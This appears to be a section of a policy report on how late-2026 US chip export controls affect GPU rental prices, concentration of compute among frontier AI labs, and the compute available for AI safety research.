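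Access to credit is probably the main difference between the hyperscalers and the neoclouds. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to Brookings, a think tank, and they can pay for much of this out of profits. Neoclouds borrow for short periods against their hardware. Second Order by TKN's *Neoclouds Stack* (2026), a newsletter article, reports that in October Nebius took a 364-day loan from Citi while investors in riskier companies' bonds waited for the midterm elections. Nebius is one of the larger neoclouds, so smaller ones presumably found it even harder to borrow.

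Differences in borrowing costs can be as large as the savings from the controls. If one company borrows at 5 percent and another at 12, the second pays $42,000 more a year in interest on a $600,000 server with eight B300s. Spread over every hour of the year, that is 60 cents per chip, or 8 percent of the $7.19 rate. Most estimates of the discount from the controls are about 20 percent or less, and those for the H200 alone are 2 to 4 percent. A credit squeeze like November's could therefore cancel the discount for neoclouds, the companies most likely to rent to small customers.

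### What small renters were offered in late 2026

For most of 2026, small renters paid more and had trouble finding machines. SpaceX charged them 25 to 55 percent more than its biggest customers for Blackwell chips until it cut its prices in late November. The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* reports that start-ups reselling rented cloud capacity were finding it harder to get enough compute and that some had started buying their own chips.

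The November price cut removed the extra charge, though the export rule probably didn't cause it. Parekh notes that either side can end SpaceX's contracts on 90 days' notice. This suits a lab with many suppliers, but a start-up whose only cluster is in Memphis would have three months to find another if SpaceX ended its contract.

By December some start-ups had too much compute. Faisal (2026), in *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power*, explains that they signed long, expensive contracts while chips were scarce and keep paying when the servers sit idle between training runs. Not all of these sellers are in trouble, since brokers mentioned one well-known start-up that earns tens of millions of dollars a month and is reselling its spare capacity. Resold capacity may suit smaller firms because they can rent it without committing for several years.

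But buyers on long fixed-price contracts don't benefit from a fall in rates until their term ends. A start-up that signed for 1,000 B300s in October at $7.72 per GPU-hour would pay $4.6 million more over a year than a competitor that signed on 24 November at $7.19.

### How much compute each lab uses

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five frontier labs used for research, training and serving customers at the end of 2025. The labs inside Google, Meta and SpaceX (SpaceXAI, formerly xAI) mostly use their parent companies' machines.

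| Lab | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% range | Share of the five | Main chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 28% | Nvidia |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 26% | Google's TPUs |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 19% | Amazon's Trainium, TPUs, Nvidia |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 16% | Nvidia |
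| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 10% | Nvidia |

Together the five used less than half of the AI compute then running worldwide. Ownership is more concentrated. Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of all AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent at the start of 2024. A chip freed by export controls is therefore likely to go first to one of these companies.

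The table is a year old, and Anthropic has been catching up since. It spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You, Epoch AI). Its spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. OpenAI had planned to spend about $50 billion in 2026, an average of $12.5 billion a quarter. Anthropic's revenue had also overtaken OpenAI's by August, at annual rates of about $65 billion and just over $40 billion, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (Josh You and Lynette Bye, 2026).

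Labs would probably use much of any extra compute to develop better models. Downing reports that most of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026 went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers. So a lab that gets more chips may serve more users and also pull further ahead of its competitors.

Labs that use Google's or Amazon's chips depend less on Nvidia's decisions. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* estimates that three quarters of Google's compute comes from its own TPUs. Amazon's Trainium chips took up about half of the power in Anthropic's data centres at the end of 2025. Nvidia could seriously harm OpenAI or Meta by moving them down its queue, but it has much less power over Google DeepMind.

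These labs still compete with Nvidia's customers for TSMC's production and for high-bandwidth memory. Broadcom, which helps Google produce TPUs, doubled its shipments of TPU compute in one quarter, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. If a ban on exports to China led Nvidia to give up factory capacity, TSMC could use some of it for TPUs, which would help a lab that hardly uses Nvidia's chips.

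Bogaart and colleagues also report that new AI compute installed each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that pace, quarterly additions grow by 4.4 percent in less than three weeks. Nvidia would have increased American designers' 2026 output by the same percentage if it had made B300s instead of the H200s in Hong Kong. A gain that small affects the balance between labs only if one or two of them get most of it.

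### What extra chips do to the concentration index

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which sums the squares of companies' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and five equal companies score 2,000. Suppose four labs hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 units of compute, which gives an index of 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. An export control then frees ten more units.

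| Who gets the ten units | Units held afterwards | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| All four, in proportion | 44, 33, 22, 11 | 3,000 |
| The largest lab | 50, 30, 20, 10 | 3,223 |
| The smallest lab | 40, 30, 20, 20 | 2,727 |
| A new fifth lab | 40, 30, 20, 10, 10 | 2,562 |

The HHI rises when the extra compute goes to a lab whose share is above the HHI divided by 10,000. Here that threshold is 30 percent, so one extra unit for the second lab would barely change the index.

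Epoch AI's median estimates give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of about 2,220 for the five real labs. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated, and a rise of more than 100 points is significant. Extra chips raise the HHI if they go to a lab whose share is already above about 22 percent. Extra chips for OpenAI or Google DeepMind would therefore raise concentration, while a modest number for Anthropic, Meta or SpaceXAI would lower it slightly.

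The next table adds two amounts of freed capacity to the end-2025 figures. The smaller, 250,000 H100-equivalents, is a generous guess at how much compute the remote-access rule had moved from Chinese tenants to other customers by late November. The larger is roughly all the compute that Chinese companies rented abroad.

| Who gets the freed compute | HHI after 250,000 | HHI after 1 million |
|---|---|---|
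| All five labs, in proportion | 2,219 | 2,219 |
| OpenAI | 2,278 | 2,523 |
| Anthropic | 2,210 | 2,305 |
| SpaceXAI | 2,139 | 2,079 |
| Ten new labs, in equal parts | 2,050 | 1,660 |

These changes would be smaller in late 2026 because the labs have grown. If all five have tripled their compute since the end of 2025, giving the whole million to OpenAI would raise the index by about 80 points instead of 300.

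Ordinary business deals can affect lab concentration more than the controls do. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, SpaceX's data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Using end-2025 figures, moving that compute from SpaceXAI to Anthropic raises the index by 140 points, to about 2,360. Giving OpenAI the 250,000 freed by the rule would add only 59 points.

The uncertainty in the data is also larger than most of these effects. If Google DeepMind's compute was at the top of its range, the index was already about 2,450. A 59-point change would be too small to detect in such estimates.

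### The argument that controls protect American incumbents

Export controls may help American labs most by weakening their competitors. Chinese labs publish the weights of many of their models, so any cloud company can run them, and competition pushes their price towards the cost of compute. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated in June that open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January. If Chinese labs had less compute and fell further behind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could charge more.

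The controls make compute more expensive for Chinese labs. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* tentatively estimates that Chinese companies pay about 60 percent more for compute than they would without the controls. Brookings says start-ups suffer most because they are short of both capital and chips.

Anthropic has published an essay urging Washington to tighten controls on Chinese labs' compute. Its stated reason is that democracies need a commanding lead, but it also competes with the labs it wants to restrict. Before the current rules, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) had already listed the centralisation of power among the risks of using compute as a policy tool.

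The evidence from November 2026 only partly supports this argument. Chinese companies did lose access to some compute, and Tencent warned of delays to a future model. But American labs were not charging more. Parekh reports that Anthropic's token prices fell 49 percent between late August and the end of November, while the rent for a B200 rose 48 percent. Most of that period came before the rule, so a later effect is still possible. The figures suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic were competing hard with each other as well as with Chinese models.

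The November rule also doesn't appear to stop an American or Malaysian cloud company from running a Chinese model whose weights are already public. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American-equipped data centres help Chinese models spread. Any relief for American incumbents should therefore come later, when Chinese labs release models trained with less compute. If the four-month gap widens during 2027, that would support this argument, though Chinese labs could also fall behind for other reasons.

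### The argument that freed chips reach smaller firms

The opposite view is that smaller companies are more likely than frontier labs to rent the capacity that the November rule freed, because the machines were in Asia and traders offered only a few thousand of them.

Two events that month fit this view. Neoclouds in Asia were trying to rent spare B300s to American customers, and Anthropic decided to give up about 50,000 H200s, roughly 4 percent of the compute it was using at the end of 2025. A lab that wanted to keep compute away from its competitors would be unlikely to give up those chips, although H200s are two generations old and Anthropic has newer chips on order.

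Nobody has published a list of who rented the Asian machines. Parekh expects the curbs to make more chips available to frontier labs such as Anthropic and OpenAI in the short term. If cloud companies are short of power and cannot add more computing hours to the market, they may keep part of the benefit, as Midwestern refineries did with cheap crude oil.

The rule will affect the rental market most around 17 February 2027, when existing Chinese tenants will need licences to stay. After that, most of the freed capacity will be chips Nvidia has not yet made. Companies with long contracts, finished buildings and cheap credit are well placed to get them. American cloud companies also have an advantage in Southeast Asia, because buyers with US headquarters are exempt from the new licence there.

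Smaller firms probably gained something from the machines that became available in November, while the larger labs are likely to gain more from new production. If the servers that Dell and Supermicro held back from Southeast Asia go to neoclouds that rent by the hour, that would be an early sign that Nvidia is spreading its supply more widely than its past sales suggest.

### Concentration in America and worldwide

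A control can make the American market less concentrated and the world market more so. If four American labs have 40, 30, 20 and 10 units and two Chinese labs have 10 each, the index for all six is 2,222. A control then shifts five units from each Chinese lab to the smallest American lab.

| | Before the control | After the control |
|---|---|---|
| American labs | 40, 30, 20, 10 | 40, 30, 20, 20 |
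| Chinese labs | 10, 10 | 5, 5 |
| HHI, American labs only | 3,000 | 2,727 |
| HHI, all six labs | 2,222 | 2,326 |

The American index falls because the smallest lab catches up, but the worldwide index rises because that lab ends up bigger than the Chinese labs were. If the ten units had gone to the largest American lab instead, both indexes would have risen, the worldwide one to 2,743. If they had gone to a new American lab, both would have fallen.

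At the start of 2026, Chinese companies together had about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including rented and smuggled chips. That was only 1.6 times OpenAI's compute, and it was divided among many companies and uses. Most Chinese labs therefore probably have less compute than any of the five American frontier labs, though ByteDance may be an exception. Moving compute from these smaller labs to an American frontier lab would make the world market more concentrated.

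Bogaart and colleagues estimate that 72 percent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10 percent to China. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage at nine to one. The split would be lopsided even without the controls, because Chinese companies spend much less on AI. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion on AI projects in 2025 alone.

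The AI Futures Project's figures give a rough split between the effects of spending and export controls on Chinese companies' compute. Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much on AI chips as American ones in 2025. If each dollar also bought 1.6 times less compute because of the controls, they got about 6.4 times less compute in total. Without the controls, the same spending would have bought them about four times less compute than American companies got. This may understate the effect of the controls, since Chinese companies would probably spend more if they could buy the best chips.

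Scarcity could also make Chinese AI development more concentrated. Parrack considers the possibility that China pools its compute while the United States cannot. In the example, merging the two weakened Chinese labs would raise the worldwide index again, from 2,326 to 2,361, but would also give the American leaders a stronger competitor.

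## What changes for safety research and public-interest users

AI safety researchers could gain from export controls if renting compute became cheaper, or if a lab with extra chips gave some to its safety team.

### Who does safety research, and on whose machines

How much the rental rate matters to safety researchers depends on where they get their compute.

| User | Usual sources of compute | Does a lower rental rate help? |
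|---|---|---|
| Safety teams inside labs | Internal budget | Only if managers pass on the saving |
| Universities | Their own machines, public clusters, grants, cloud credits | On the part they rent |
| Government testing institutes | Public clusters, access through the developer | Very little |
| Nonprofit evaluators | Grants spent on rental or model access, donated machines | On the part they rent |

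The effect on researchers also depends on the kind of research they do. An evaluator who tests how a closed model behaves pays for tokens, and the developer or its cloud provider runs the model. A researcher who studies a model's inner workings, or retrains it to see how its behaviour changes, needs its weights and a set of accelerators. In autumn 2026, Anthropic's token prices roughly halved, so an evaluator could buy almost twice as many tokens with the same money. B200 rents rose 48 percent, so a researcher renting those chips got about a third fewer hours for the same money.

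### Public programmes in the United States and Britain

The main American programme is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which connects academic researchers with computing, data and models from government and company partners. It began as a two-year pilot in January 2024, but GovExec (2026) reports that it is becoming permanent. The National Science Foundation, which leads it, counts more than 800 research projects so far.

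*Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that in September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a NAIRR operations centre. The money pays for a national portal, training and user support, while partners supply most of the computing. NSF announced that one partner, the cloud company Voltage Park, would give one million H100 hours, about equal to running 114 chips nonstop for a year. Bruch lists interpretability, the study of how models work inside, among NAIRR's goals, alongside security and trust. But NAIRR serves every science, and NSF's announcements do not show how much of the compute goes to AI safety.

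Britain's equivalent is the AI Research Resource, a set of public supercomputers. The UK government's *AI Research Resource* page lists Isambard-AI in Bristol and Zenith in Cambridge. Isambard-AI has 5,444 Nvidia chips, which the government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025) counts as H100s, so it can deliver at most 48 million GPU hours a year. At $2.74 an hour, the mid-October rate for H100s at neoclouds, renting that many hours would cost about $130 million.

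Researchers from 43 universities used the British machines for 414 projects, according to *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026). The consultancy London Economics, which evaluated the programme for the government, found that capacity had been sufficient but that demand was starting to approach the limit. Start-ups are one reason. The University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund* announces awards of up to 1 million GPU hours each for companies that the state fund backs. Ten awards of the maximum size would use a fifth of a year's capacity.

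A research group can apply for up to 10,000 hours over three months, according to Isambard-AI's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI*. Larger projects could request between 50,000 and 1.4 million hours in an open call that closed in July 2026. UKRI, the state research funder, aimed that call at AI for science and named fields such as fusion and medical research. It didn't name AI safety, though a safety project might have qualified under "AI-driven research and scientific discovery". The awards included no cash, so groups had to pay their staff from other grants.

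Salmon also reports an estimate by Technopolis, another consultancy, that national programmes meet about 15 percent of British demand for advanced compute. Technopolis puts total demand at 33 to 40 billion H100 hours a year. The two figures are hard to reconcile, because Isambard-AI running nonstop would supply less than 0.2 percent of 33 billion hours. The 15 percent probably reflects answers to Technopolis's survey, which drew heavily on existing users of the national machines. The total demand estimate also looks too high, since it implies almost 4 million H100s running nonstop, about a tenth of the world's AI compute.

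The British government has promised more than £1 billion to make the programme twenty times larger by 2030. American controls could let that money buy slightly more computing power, because when Nvidia can't sell chips in China, it can sell them in Britain as easily as in the United States. A 5 percent fall in prices would save £50 million on £1 billion of purchases.

### What a fixed budget buys

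A $1 million grant to a university group for renting B200s would buy about 218,000 hours at $4.59 an hour, Silicon Data's rate a year before its latest reading. That is enough to run about 25 chips for a year. At the latest rate of $7.21, the same grant would buy about 139,000 hours, enough for about 16 chips.

In November 2026 one index of B300 rents fell 7 percent, and the new rule on remote access may have caused some or all of that fall. If B200 rents fell by the same percentage, to $6.71 an hour, the grant would buy about 149,000 hours, and the group would regain 10,000 of the 79,000 hours it had lost. To regain all 79,000, the rate would have to fall by 36 percent, which is more than the highest estimate of the controls' effect on American prices.

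The $7.21 rate already includes any discount from the earlier controls. If they lowered it by 5 percent, the group would have paid $7.59 without them and received about 7,000 fewer hours. The group could gain more by changing chips. At $2.74 an hour, $1 million rents 365,000 hours on an H100, which has a little under half the computing performance of a B200, so the total is equivalent to about 160,000 B200 hours. The two prices come from different indexes, so the size of this gain is uncertain. The H100 also has less memory, which rules it out for some work on large models.

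Many academics would not notice a change in rents. Almost half of the users in Technopolis's survey worked on local or private clusters, and national facilities provided just under a third of academic use. Safety researchers outside the labs also have a few dedicated machines. The Center for AI Safety's *Compute Cluster* offers free time on 80 A100s, roughly equal to 25 H100s, so changes in rents do not affect its users.

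Tighter controls could also hinder outside researchers. They cannot inspect the weights of closed American models, so they study models with public weights, many of which come from Chinese labs. If those labs fall behind for lack of compute, the models that outsiders can inspect will be further from the frontier. Nobody seems to have measured this effect, and American companies could offset it by releasing more weights.

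### What labs give their safety teams

Inside a lab, extra chips help safety research only if managers assign them to it. Anthropic seems to be the only frontier lab to have published the share of compute it uses for safety. Safety work took about 6 percent of its research and development compute in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs regularly disclose how they divide compute.

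That share covers one week and was measured by Anthropic itself. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic also cautions that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, so the share does not measure total effort on safety. A safety team might be short of people rather than compute. Olson's *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026) suggests that everyone working on safety at these companies might fit on one transatlantic flight.

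Still, 6 percent of a frontier lab's research compute is a large amount. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to Josh You of Epoch AI. If two thirds of that went to research and development, as its spending in the first half of the year roughly suggests, safety work received about $400 million in three months. If export controls gave Anthropic 5 percent more compute and it divided the total the same way, safety work would gain about $20 million a quarter. Raising the safety share from 6 to 7 percent would add about $67 million a quarter without any new chips.

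A lab may not keep dividing its compute the same way as it grows. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. One source told Fortune (2024) that the company never explained whether this meant 20 percent each year or 5 percent a year for four years. All of Fortune's sources said that the team never received close to 20 percent and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra GPUs.

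OpenAI was not short of new chips in that period. Epoch AI estimates that its compute grew from about 103,000 H100-equivalents in 2023 to 386,000 in 2024. The episode involved one team more than two years ago, but it is the best-documented case of a lab's compute growing while its safety researchers were short of it.

Labs also use compute to monitor their own models. In August 2026, OpenAI said its new safety monitoring used about 20 percent extra compute, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). At that rate, a lab that uses 100 hours of compute for its work uses another 20 for monitoring, which is 17 percent of the total. If the lab counted monitoring as safety work, it could report a far higher share than Anthropic's 6 percent without doing more research, so published shares are hard to compare without a common definition.

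Two recent proposals would directly change how labs divide their compute. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that labs disclose how they use compute, have an independent auditor check the figures, and then move compute away from making models more capable. In their illustrative example, research that doesn't advance capabilities rises from 4 to 11 percent of a lab's compute. If the share stayed at 4 percent, the lab would need 2.75 times as many chips to give that research the same amount of compute.

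*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. If the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent at full speed, moving compute from customers to safety research early on lowers it to 51 percent. If the probability starts at 25 percent, the same shift lowers it to 14 percent. These numbers depend on assumptions about how quickly safety research produces results, which nobody knows. The model takes the lab's supply of compute as given, so the whole reduction comes from dividing it differently.

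### Oversight and dependence

Some people see an advantage in concentrating compute in a few firms under American law, because regulators would have fewer firms to monitor. Sastry and colleagues explain that compute suits this kind of oversight because large data centres are hard to hide, cloud companies already count chip hours for billing, and providers can cut customers off. Sastry and colleagues also calculated in 2024 that a training run of 10^26 operations would cost at least $100 million at on-demand prices, so a reporting rule with that threshold would not affect universities and start-ups.

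They also consider whether one joint international project could be safer than many separate ones. It could be if every developer has to pay a large fixed cost for security, but they note that separate teams might find safety methods faster. The joint project they consider would be publicly run, so the argument is weaker support for private concentration.

Sastry and colleagues are wary of central control over compute. Companies might capture the regulator, and governments with such power have entrenched inequality and suppressed dissent. Devices that let an authority shut chips down remotely would also give attackers a target. They recommend limiting controls to industrial-scale compute, protecting privacy, and reviewing thresholds often. They also want to narrow the gap between industry and academia, partly because that gap concentrates power.

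Oversight isn't guaranteed even when there are few firms to watch. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that American, European and British rules have all relied on figures that developers report themselves. President Trump revoked the American reporting requirement in January 2025, and Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release only by agreement with their developers. Billing records could provide a check on developers' figures, but they don't cover machines that a company runs for itself, as Google does for Google DeepMind. Ansari cites an estimate that meters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to spread widely.

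Outside testers already depend on the firms they test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 assessment of whether its model Opus 4.6 could automate AI research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic based its conclusion mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, because most of the tests had become too easy for the model. METR needed harder tests and more information from inside the company, which cheaper chips would not have provided.

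Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to its own risk teams'. That would give them better information, but Anthropic could withdraw the access, and AI companies have a poor record of keeping voluntary promises. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) records that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approach dangerous thresholds.

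The argument for concentration therefore depends on a regulator with legal power to inspect and its own means of checking. Without one, concentration mostly increases dependence. Export controls have little effect on either side of this argument, since American firms would hold most of the world's AI compute even without them.

### Public clusters, credits and reserved capacity

Governments and companies can also give compute to safety researchers directly. The table lists several such measures, valued at $2.74 per H100 hour except for the three originally stated in dollars.

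| Measure | Approximate value | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| 7% lower rental rate | $75,000 for a group spending $1 million | Everyone who rents, in proportion to spending |
| British award of 10,000 hours | $27,000 | One project |
| British open-call award | $137,000 to $3.8 million | One project |
| Center for AI Safety's cluster | $600,000 a year | Outside safety researchers |
| Voltage Park's gift to NAIRR | $2.7 million | American researchers in all fields |
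| Nvidia's British pledge | $50 million a year | British safety researchers |
| One more percentage point of Anthropic's research compute | $270 million a year | Anthropic's safety teams |

In October 2026, Nvidia pledged $250 million over five years, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research*. Researchers will receive computing time from British cloud companies, not money. A 7 percent fall in rents would be worth as much to them only if they were spending more than $660 million a year on rented machines. But the pledge would make the researchers depend on the company that sells the chips.

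Labs also fund outside research, but money alone doesn't remove the obstacles to work that needs frontier models and a lot of compute. OpenAI has contributed to the Alignment Project, a fund for independent alignment research, and also argues that independent researchers often struggle to do such work.

Cash and credits let researchers choose which machines to use, and Sastry and colleagues note that many economists prefer cash to help in kind. A public cluster is more useful when the market has sold out, as it had for on-demand H100s in February 2026. However, public clusters age. Isambard-AI fell from eleventh to fifteenth in a world ranking of supercomputers in the year to November 2026. Officials also decide who gets time on public clusters, and may prefer fusion research or start-ups to AI safety.

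A government could instead require cloud companies to reserve some computing hours for research. Sastry and colleagues suggest reserving capacity at subsidised rates for poorer countries, and the same method could work for safety researchers. The GAIN AI Act would have given American buyers priority over Chinese ones, but reserved nothing for research.

The 25 percent duty on H200s bound for China could pay for more safety compute than a ban is likely to free up. The roughly $600 million due on the October quarter's sales would rent 219 million H100 hours, more than four times what Isambard-AI can deliver in a year. But Congress would have to set the money aside for safety compute, and the revenue stopped when Nvidia halted the sales in November.
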